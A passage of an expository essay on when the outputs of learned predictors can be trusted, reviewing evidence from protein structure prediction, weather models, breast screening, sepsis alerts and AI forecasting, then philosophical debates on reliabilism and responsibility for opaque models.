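The tests almost rule out the third hypothesis. The other two both imply a perfect score, so the second remains four times as probable as the first, and another million successes of the same kind would not change that ratio. If the person had started with 4% for the first hypothesis and 1% for the second, they would have given the predictor an 80% chance of working everywhere after the same tests.

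Those starting figures have to come from other grounds. Newton's law of gravity depends only on masses and distances, so we have reason to expect it to hold for an icy comet as it does for a rocky planet. Tests of its parts and derivations from it in other fields support that expectation. We usually have no comparable reason to expect a network that works on familiar cases to work on unfamiliar ones. The networks that predicted orbits by continuing an ellipse had excellent scores, but their method would fail for a body that passes close to a large planet.

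Part of the reason to trust a theory on new kinds of case is that it has succeeded on new kinds before. Newton's theory worked for planets, moons, comets and tides. Each new kind counts as one trial, and there are few of them. After successes on ten new kinds in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the theory fails on less than about 26% of kinds, and even that generously assumes the next kind is a random draw. A network can build the same sort of record. Success at ten new hospitals counts as ten trials, however many patients each hospital has.

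## The records of learned predictors in biology, weather, medicine and forecasting

Several learned predictors now have public records long enough to judge. The strictest tests are in biology, where a blind contest called the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories which protein structures they are about to solve by experiment, and release only the amino acid sequences. Teams submit predicted structures, and assessors compare these with the experimental results. Assessors may not compete in the categories they judge. A program can't have trained on the experimental structure it is trying to predict, although it may have trained on the structure of a similar protein.

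### Protein structures

A common score at CASP lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts how many amino acids fall near their true positions. It uses four distances in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of most atoms):

score = (% within 1 + % within 2 + % within 4 + % within 8) ÷ 4

A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within these distances scores about 84. In 2020 AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4, and many of its structures were about as accurate as experimental ones. Two years later, programs built around AlphaFold2 were much better at predicting how several proteins fit together in a complex. By 2024 progress seemed to have levelled off. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* that at least one entrant in that year's contest got the overall fold right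 for each protein domain. Programs still had trouble with irregular stretches and with proteins that change shape when they bind to others.

The known weak spots are cases where related sequences or structures give the predictor little information. AlphaFold gets much of its information from a protein's evolutionary relatives. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so a large family of related sequences contains clues about which parts are close together. Some viral proteins have few known relatives, and an antibody and its target have no long shared evolutionary history. Complexes of antibodies and their targets are a major failure area for deep learning, according to CASP. For RNA, learned methods were usually no better than older ones in 2024, and both failed badly when no related structure was known.

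CASP, the international protein structure prediction competition, made immune complexes a separate category in 2026, and the results came out in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places, including for immune complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among their candidates. A first place shows that the team beat its rivals, but not how many of its winning structures were good enough to use.

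AlphaFold also shows users which parts of a prediction may be wrong. It gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances between that amino acid and nearby atoms would match an experiment. Scores above 90 count as very high, and scores below 50 often mark stretches with no fixed shape. Because AlphaFold can predict two parts of a protein correctly but misplace them relative to each other, a separate output estimates how large that error may be. CASP has found that such self-assessments are consistently reliable.

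AlphaFold's predictions are less reliable for fine detail. A published crystal structure is an interpretation of an electron density map, which shows where the electrons in the crystal are. In a stricter check published in *Nature Methods* in 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with 102 of these maps, which they had made without using the published structures. The published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, and the predictions 0.56. Some of the difference came from a slight warping of the whole chain, which matters little to a biologist interested in one small region. But even AlphaFold's most confident predictions had errors about twice as large as those of good experiments, and about 10% of them had errors too serious for detailed work such as drug design.

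Crystal structures are also an imperfect standard, because packing can bend a protein. When Terwilliger and colleagues compared crystals of the same protein packed in different ways, the structures typically differed by 0.6 ångströms, while AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from crystal structures by 1.0 ångström. Still, a drug team that picks 20 high-confidence regions should expect about two to be badly wrong, and it can't tell which two from the confidence score. Terwilliger's team recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses, which is sensible whether or not they count as knowledge.

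*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for the places where proteins meet into probabilities that the predicted contact is good enough, which makes the scores easier to interpret. Its method, isotonic regression, sorts known cases by score and fits a success rate that never falls as the score rises. If 65 of 100 known cases with a certain score were good enough, a new prediction with that score gets a probability of about 65%. As with any calibration, this works only if the new protein resembles the known ones.

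A predictor can be accurate without reliably indicating when it is likely to be wrong. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) reported that general-purpose coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search biological databases, but did barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts.

CASP's sample is small. The 2024 contest used just over 150 targets, while AlphaFold has made 200 million predictions, and in May 2026 an atlas from another program, ESMFold2, greatly increased the number of predicted structures (Callaway and Naddaf, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). The sample also isn't random, because CASP can use only proteins whose structures a laboratory has solved.

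### Weather

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Traditional forecasts simulate the atmosphere using the laws of physics. Learned models train on decades of past weather, usually from a reconstruction called ERA5. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics-based model, so the learned models get some of their physics, and some of their errors, from the traditional method.

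Forecasters often run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, to show how uncertain the outcome is. A standard score for ensembles is:

score = average distance from the truth − ½ × average distance between two forecasts in the ensemble

A lower score is better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 18 degrees. An ensemble of two forecasts, 16 and 20, has an average distance of 2 from the truth. The average distance between two forecasts picked at random from the ensemble, allowing the same one twice, is also 2. The score subtracts half of that second distance from the first, so it is 2 − 1 = 1. If both forecasts were 21, the score would be 3, because each is 3 degrees off and there is no distance between them to subtract.

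Learned models do well on such scores. ECMWF began running its own learned model every day in February 2025 and added a learned ensemble that July. It kept its physics-based system, so forecasters can compare the two.

Global averages reveal little about dangerous storms, because tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, therefore tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. On 2025 storms, Google DeepMind's FGN forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but made them too weak. ERA5 also underestimates these winds, and the researchers suspect that the models learned the error from it.

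The comparison included only cyclones that happened, so the researchers could not count false alarms. They also scored positions only for storms that enough of the forecasts had picked up, which left 41 of the 53 storms from 2025. In an earlier benchmark, an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the learned ensembles tested.

Cyclones of this strength are rare, but the models had examples of them in their training data. A 2025 study by Qiang Sun and colleagues tested how a model performs without such examples. They trained several versions of a weather model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, removing every cyclone in the top three of the five hurricane categories from one version's data. They then had each version forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version that had seen only weaker storms could not forecast them accurately. Yet all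 the versions forecast global weather about equally well overall, so the usual daily scores would not have revealed the problem.

Other versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They had some success with category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they could apply what they had learned from storms elsewhere.

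Later studies support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues next studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought about twice as much rain as anything in the training data for that region. GraphCast, another learned model, forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to similar storms from other parts of the world in the training data, and they found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several learned models, which underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much.

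Learned models can have trouble with storms that take unusual paths, as well as with unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly.

This kind of failure is hard to notice from the forecast itself, because a model that cannot represent a record storm will forecast a weaker one that looks ordinary. The spread of the ensemble may not help, since Chalumeau and colleagues found that the learned ensembles also gave inaccurate estimates of their uncertainty. The best warning is probably a physics-based forecast that disagrees, which is a good reason to keep running physics-based models.

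Researchers may also be able to prepare tests in advance. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a way to generate gray swans, which are plausible events that have not been observed. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm turned west into the United States, like Hurricane Sandy. Because a model produced the storm, anyone using it as a test would need an independent simulation to supply the right answer.

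### Medicine

In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

Screening can miss a cancer that a doctor then diagnoses before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues followed the women for two years to find these interval cancers and published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

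| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with the software, and in earlier results radiologists had 44% less reading work. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the software, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

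Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, occurred. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, though finding them earlier may still have helped, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many women benefited.

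The trial is still much better evidence than a score on stored images. A test set can show how well software sorts mammograms, but patients depend on how radiologists use its output, which they might trust too readily or ignore. The trial measured the results of radiologists using the software, and the researchers didn't need to know how the software worked to do this. Random assignment also made the two groups similar in age, breast density and everything else that might matter, including things nobody recorded.

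The result may not carry over to another country, a different make of mammography machine or a later version of the software. A clinic can watch for some problems, such as a sudden change in how many women it calls back. But the clinic may take up to two years to learn that it is missing cancers.

A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can happen without such a trial. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, sold the model as an add-on. It had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the AUC was only 0.63. At a threshold Epic recommended, the results were:

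- alerts: 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total
- alerts that were right: 843, or 12% of alerts
- patients with sepsis whom the model missed: 1,709 out of 2,552, or 67%

Part of the gap may exist because Epic and Wong's team defined sepsis differently. Either way, most alerts at that hospital were for patients without sepsis. The model was a fairly simple formula, but hospitals could not inspect it because Epic kept the details secret. They could still have found the problem by first running the model on their own patients without showing staff the alerts, then counting the errors, since doctors can diagnose sepsis within days.

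### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests ask questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a tournament for AI systems, or bots, and gives some of the same questions to ten professional forecasters. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of each team and compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the comparison is essentially:

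bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 70% chance, the professionals give it 80%, and it happens, the bots score about −13. They would score zero if both teams had given the same probability.

| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
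| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025 the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was well under 1%, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no statistically significant gap. The uncertainty is still considerable. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so a modest advantage for either side is possible.

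The best bots were much better than the rest. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1. A record applies only to the system that earned it, so someone who uses an ordinary bot can't assume it forecasts as well as the best ones.

AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest mainly for people. No AI had won it before. The winner of a contest with many entrants has usually had luck as well as skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, which are weaker evidence than head-to-head tests. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so this caution runs against his interest.

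The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems rely on prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events, and so will overreact to news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the objection identifies a real risk, because a system that copies good market prices can score well yet be of little help on a question that has no market.

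Both sides agree that the record mostly covers short-term questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the best AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how the systems' accuracy declines on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, such as how a candidate's win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If that candidate loses, nobody finds out whether the forecast was good.

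It is also hard to judge a forecast from one outcome, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times out of ten. It takes roughly 84 forecasts of 70% to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 80% of the time. A contest can collect that many in a season or two, but only if the events are a few months away. Users can reasonably be more cautious when good forecasters disagree, when a question's deadline is distant, or when no similar event has happened before.

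### Feedback, trials and new cases

The four fields differ in how quickly errors come to light and in how much evidence each record contains.

| Field | Time until the truth is known | Trials | New kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | months at CASP, often never elsewhere | about 150 targets per contest | common for viruses and antibodies |
| Weather | hours to two weeks | thousands of places every day | rare, but often disastrous |
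| Breast screening | up to two years | 106,000 women, 775 cancers | whenever machines, patients or software change |
| World events | weeks to months, sometimes decades | about 100 shared questions per season | frequent |

The counts differ less than they seem to. Neighbouring towns have much the same weather, so a thousand correct forecasts on one calm day are closer to one success than to a thousand. Chalumeau and colleagues had only 53 hurricane-strength cyclones from a full year. The evidence about missed cancers in the Swedish trial comes from 175 women, not 106,000.

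Learned weather models have the strongest record on ordinary cases, and forecasters would soon notice any decline in accuracy. If the models fail, forecasters can still use another method. Protein prediction has good confidence scores, but there are few checks on most of its predictions. Medical screening has the best evidence of practical benefit, but doctors learn of its misses slowly. In forecasting events, almost every question is new in some respect, which makes the recent results impressive but also makes it harder to tell which future questions they apply to.

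### Reliability on easy questions

People ask general-purpose language models about almost anything, so these models have no single field in which to build a record. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions came in 136 families of four, and those in the same family required the same skill but differed in details such as names or layout. The study put each question to each model six times.

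On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly, four times each. The same five models averaged 86%. Requiring all 16 answers to be right makes small differences between models larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind under this rule.

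If errors were independent, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy of 97.8% would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

It actually scored 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. This helps its score but makes asking again a poor way to check an answer, since the model will usually repeat a mistake. Asking again is more useful with a weaker model, whose wrong answers vary more.

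The figures exaggerate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. On the original question from each family, individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had discarded questions that more than one of the four testers missed. Nobody asked the testers the same thing repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

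A model's performance on one question was also a poor predictor of its performance on similar ones. In most of the families where any of the 12 best models made errors, their errors were all on one of the four questions about the picture. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but there were few mistakes on the other three.

Users can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict where the models will go wrong. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In the wider set of questions the researchers built the test from, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models.

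## Is reliability enough for justified trust?

Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, but few could say which features they go by. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, their belief about who is calling is justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Critics reply that people also need some access to what justifies their beliefs, such as evidence they could cite.

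Reliabilism is appealing for people who use learned predictors, since they seldom have evidence of that kind. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that if someone believes every output of a model, the probability that one of these beliefs is true equals the model's accuracy over the relevant situations. On this view, high accuracy would justify the beliefs even if nobody understood the model. But accuracy on a test is easier to measure than accuracy in the situations that matter, and some philosophers think science needs more than accuracy.

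### Computational reliabilism

The philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied reliabilism to computer simulations. They compare a scientist using a simulation to a mathematician making a claim about all whole numbers. The mathematician can't check every number, but can establish the claim by another method, such as induction. Scientists can't survey every step of a long computation either, so they need another way to justify believing the result. The central principle of computational reliabilism is:

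if a belief results from a reliable computational process, the belief is justified

Durán and Formanek also want scientists to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match observations
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes to the model
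- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the same methods
- expert knowledge

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. In this version, a reliable system is one that would usually give true or scientifically adequate outputs over an appropriate range of cases. A good record is evidence of reliability, but a system could have a good record by luck. Durán sorts the evidence into three types of indicator:

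- Technical performance includes accuracy, the handling of data and errors, and tests on data unlike the training data.
- Scientific practice covers how well the system's makers have built in the concepts, theories and expertise of the field.
- Social assessment covers what happens after the output appears, when other scientists try to replicate it, argue about it and compare it with what they already accept.

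Durán applies these to BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs. Early in 2020, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. On technical performance, the system used a search method with a long record of success. On scientific practice, it drew on a knowledge graph, a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. According to the graph, baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells, as well as signals involved in inflammation. The social assessment came when a physician named Favalli warned that blocking those signals could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. Richardson's team largely accepted the warning for patients with weak immune systems, and research on the drug continued.

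This is an easy case for the theory, because biologists could see the proposed mechanism in the graph and check it. Durán therefore imagines a version of BenevolentAI that has none of this biology but still suggests a drug. He thinks researchers would not be justified in believing that suggestion until they had fitted it into what they knew about the disease and run clinical trials. Trials also supplied the best evidence for the real drug. In the British RECOVERY trial, 12% of hospital patients who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received usual care. The indicators had given researchers good reason to test the drug, but weaker reason to believe it worked.

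### A classifier of criminal faces

In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954, where guessing scores 0.5. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the first result.

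Durán argues that no one could justifiably call a person a criminal on this basis. The network had no connection to research on crime, and who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a face does not reveal. He adds that high accuracy does not guarantee truth, since Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted accurately but was wrong about how the planets move.

The verdict on the classifier is right, but the comparison with Ptolemy proves less than Durán suggests. Someone who used Ptolemy's tables to predict where Mars would appear next month could be justified in believing the prediction, though not in believing that Mars moved on Ptolemy's circles. A predictor can be reliable without a correct theory. The problem with the classifier was more likely in the photographs. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the facial differences Wu and Zhang reported would be expected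 if the non-criminals were smiling slightly. A held-out test from the same collection would share that flaw. A reliabilist can therefore say that the network was never reliable at detecting criminals, whatever its score. Knowledge of the subject still matters, because people who know something about crime would have been quicker to suspect the score.

### Where the indicators run out

Each of Durán's indicators depends on something scientists already have. Validation requires cases with known outcomes, and a history of success requires earlier uses on similar cases. Building theory into a model, or checking its output against theory, requires a theory that covers the case. Suppose a model predicts how a material will behave at a pressure that no laboratory can reach and no theory covers. Its makers can show that the code works and that retraining barely changes the answer, but the retrained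 models would also agree if they shared an error.

Checking a model's outputs against accepted theory can lead scientists to reject the outputs that would be most useful. Suppose 100 outputs contradict current theory and 20 of these are right. Scientists who reject all 100 avoid 80 errors but miss 20 discoveries. To tell the discoveries from the errors, they need new experiments, which they lack in the extreme-pressure case.

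A reliabilist can answer that belief in the prediction is justified as long as the model is in fact reliable at that pressure. This is consistent with the reliabilist definition of justification, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to believe. Durán and Formanek wanted scientists to have reasons for thinking a process reliable, and in this case they would have few, so it is sensible to treat the prediction as a hypothesis.

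Reliabilists also have to say which process they are judging. A prediction of how an antibody binds its target can be described as the output of AlphaFold, of AlphaFold applied to protein complexes, or of AlphaFold applied to antibodies. If these processes succeeded 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, belief in the same prediction would look justified or unjustified depending on the description. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The narrowest description with enough tested cases is usually best, but users of an opaque model may not know which features of a case affect its accuracy.

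### Rare errors with serious consequences

Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, accepted a form of reliabilism but thought that counting errors was not enough. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with software that identifies suspects from their faces. According to Humphreys, one egregious misidentification can be reason to stop regarding such software as reliable, even if it is nearly always right and the error hardly changes its success rate.

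One error can reveal a lot about how a system works. If a calculator has done 10,000 sums correctly and then gives 57 as the answer to 2 + 2, its success rate is still about 99.99%, but its owner should suspect a fault that could affect other sums. The harm an error does is a separate matter, and depends on whether other evidence can catch it. Forensic experts can tolerate an occasional false match when DNA evidence provides a check, but the same error rate may be unacceptable when there is no DNA and the match decides the case.

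Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. On the new flight path, the software tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. Formal verification, an indicator the engineers lacked but could have had, would have exposed the problem. Durán argues that people can respond to a missing check by suspending or revising their judgement of the system, without abandoning reliabilism.

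That is a good answer for Ariane 5, because engineers could read the code and work out which numbers it could not store. Nobody can yet tell from a large network's weights which inputs will cause a serious error, so often nobody knows how to supply the missing indicator.

### Users, stakes and certifiers

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) raise a further objection to the 2018 proposal in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, published in the same journal, *Minds and Machines*. They argue that people, not computers, form the beliefs in question after looking at a screen, so the process that has to be reliable includes the person.

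They use the example of KIARA, a project to build robots that explore places where there may be radioactive material. The robot's software might label an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while an experienced operator knows when to doubt it. Suppose 90 out of 100 such labels are correct, and 8 of the 12 produced near mirrors are wrong. If a novice believes all 100 labels, 90% of those beliefs are correct. If an operator ignores the labels near mirrors and believes the other 88, 86 of those beliefs are correct, or about 98%. The operator therefore forms beliefs more reliably than the novice, using the same software.

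Schmidt and Blatt also complain that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how much reliability is enough. They suggest that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. If KIARA's radiation map is wrong, people may die, so a success rate that is high enough for finding doors is too low for the map. Pragmatic encroachment is the idea that practical stakes affect whether somebody has knowledge or a justified belief, and many philosophers reject it.

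The practical advice doesn't depend on that dispute. Suppose rooms that the map shows as safe are safe 99% of the time, and an officer can check a room in two minutes with a hand-held detector. If a mistake would waste only ten minutes, the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.1 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile, but it is worthwhile if a mistake could kill someone. The officer can be equally confident that the room is safe in both cases and still act differently.

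Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a construction model, a document listing the system's main parts, the design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Computational reliabilism would therefore still need some transparency, which its supporters had hoped to avoid. Certification would be a real improvement for robots, but certifiers also need test cases, so it can't help where both data and theory are lacking.

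### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede asks what already justifies scientists in relying on things they have not checked. He considers past accuracy alone, which he finds insufficient, and then instruments and experts.

Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas. An electric field accelerates the electron, which frees more, until there is enough charge to measure. Scientists are justified in relying on the counter because radiation causes the reading. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. A physicist who simulates a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, could in principle do the arithmetic by hand. The physicist relies on the procedure because mathematicians know why and under what conditions it approximates the true motion.

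A network has no such physical link with what it predicts. It is more like a simulation, since we can inspect its arithmetic. But nobody knows what principles its learned formula embodies, if any, or when they apply. Methods for explaining single outputs don't supply this knowledge, because they mostly estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

Unlike instruments, experts can have good reasons for what they say. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist hasn't read the proof but knows that the mathematician has a good reputation and that reviewers have checked the work. These facts are reasons to believe that the mathematician has good reasons, and Duede thinks they are enough only because the proof exists and other people can evaluate it. He allows that a network might also have reasons for its outputs, but nobody could evaluate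 them, so the comparison with experts still fails.

Lange is more willing to speak of expertise and argues that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as "artificial epistemic authorities". He also examines the view that users should replace their own reasons with these systems' outputs instead of weighing the two together. A familiar objection is that such deference becomes uncritical. If the operator near the mirrors deferred in this way, she would lose the use of her own knowledge, which makes her more reliable than the novice.

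Duede concludes that relying on networks requires a new category of justification, which he expects to come partly from experiments on the models. But this category seems to include actuarial tables, which are centuries old. An insurer can use one to predict how many 70-year-olds will die next year without a physical link to their deaths, a theory of ageing or an expert's reasons. The insurer is justified in relying on the table because it summarises a large, suitable sample and earlier tables worked.

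A reader of an actuarial table can see that it divides people by age and sex, and how many people each figure covers. Someone who wants to insure deep-sea divers can see that the table has no row for them. But a network's user often can't tell whether the training data included cases like the new one. So we may need better ways to find out where an old kind of justification applies, more than we need a new kind.

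### Koskinen's argument

Even if reliability can justify a single scientist's belief, it may not be enough for science as a shared enterprise. Koskinen argues that learned models have outgrown the usual account of how scientists depend on one another. Her argument has six steps:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they can't check, often because they lack the expertise.
2. They manage this dependence by trusting people who can answer for their work. Colleagues could falsify data or cut corners, and they make value judgements, such as how to balance false alarms against missed cases.
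3. A scientist may rely on an instrument without understanding it if someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.
4. Nobody can fully understand how many learned models reach their results.
5. Nobody can take full responsibility for an instrument that they don't fully understand.
6. So nobody can answer for what such a model has learned, and the usual account doesn't cover scientists' dependence on it.

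The conclusion is about our account of trust in science and leaves open whether scientists should stop using the models. Koskinen also sees no problem when a model only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it in another way.

She grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that they discuss only reliability and say nothing about who is responsible. She illustrates the risk with a small, brightly coloured sticker that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When the sticker was in view, classifiers labelled all sorts of scenes as a toaster. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

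Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a model could count as one responsible agent, as some philosophers say of people and their notebooks. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human to be able to notice when the process goes wrong, which is often impossible with an opaque model. Andy Clark doesn't require monitoring, since people don't monitor their own memories either. But he counts a tool as part of someone's mind only if they normally accept what it provides without scrutiny, and careful scientists don't treat models that way.

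### Taking responsibility without full understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects the fifth step. He says that "taking responsibility" for a system could require fully understanding how it works inside, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can often meet the second condition for an opaque model.

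Peters supports this with the example of a three-year-old whose parents don't understand everything that goes on in his brain but are responsible if he damages something. The example shows that people can be liable for what they don't understand. But science also needs reasons to believe a claim, and the parents' liability gives nobody a reason to believe what their son says.

Peters's other example is better. Scientists don't fully know how their own minds reach conclusions, so by Koskinen's standard they could not take responsibility even for their own work. Koskinen partly anticipated this objection. She points out that scientists have to justify a claim with evidence and arguments that others can examine, however they first came up with it. Peters answers that people often make up plausible reasons afterwards, and that software can produce similar explanations for a model.

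Koskinen has the better argument on this point. If a chemist thinks of a hypothesis in a dream and then supports it with an experiment, the experiment is good evidence regardless of the dream. As Oh and Jin argued, a faithful explanation of a model's output need not be evidence about the chemical. But Koskinen's reply doesn't justify the fifth step, because developers can present evidence about how often the model is right and can answer for that evidence without understanding every weight.

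Ratti (2026) describes such partial control in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In his account, scientists have more control over a tool the better it conforms to their field's standards, which he calls tracking, and the better someone can explain its results in the field's terms, which he calls tracing. A psychiatrist who helps choose which features of brain scans a model uses, such as the thickness of the cortex, can trace more of the process than one who leaves the choice to the network. This account fits practice better than an all-or-nothing test. It also implies that scientists may have good control over a model's data and purpose but little over what it learns.

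Peters adds that Koskinen's standard could make it too easy for companies to avoid blame. If nobody can take responsibility for an opaque model, its developers have an excuse when it fails. He also notes that simpler models that people can understand often perform as well as opaque ones, especially on data with a few meaningful variables. Scientists who can use such a model avoid the problem, but no simple model matches AlphaFold at predicting protein structures.

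### AlphaFold2 as a counterexample

AlphaFold2 is also the main example in Jakob Ortmann's reply, *Of Opaque Oracles*. He argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need it to be reliable, but don't need a trusted expert who understands everything it has learned. Trustworthy researchers must have tested the system properly, and their tests must have convincingly established its reliability for the context in question.

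This changes the third step of Koskinen's argument more than it abandons it. Biologists still trust people, but these people are responsible for the test. The assessors at CASP, for example, would have been to blame if they had leaked the structures or scored the entries carelessly, but nobody had to understand AlphaFold2's weights to run the contest fairly.

Ortmann's reply can also deal with many value judgements. If a screening model misses few cancers but raises many false alarms, testers can measure both rates and doctors can decide whether the balance is acceptable, without knowing how training produced it. But testers will miss a trade-off they didn't think to measure, such as a higher error rate for a group of patients whom nobody counted separately.

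The argument is convincing for the kinds of protein that CASP has tested. It is weaker for many of AlphaFold's 200 million other predictions, because the tests show reliability only "for a given context". A biologist with an unusual viral protein can trust the assessors completely and still not know whether their results apply to it. In that case Koskinen is right that nobody can answer for the prediction, because nobody has the evidence, and a responsible assessor would admit that.

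### Disputes about facts and disputes about "trust"

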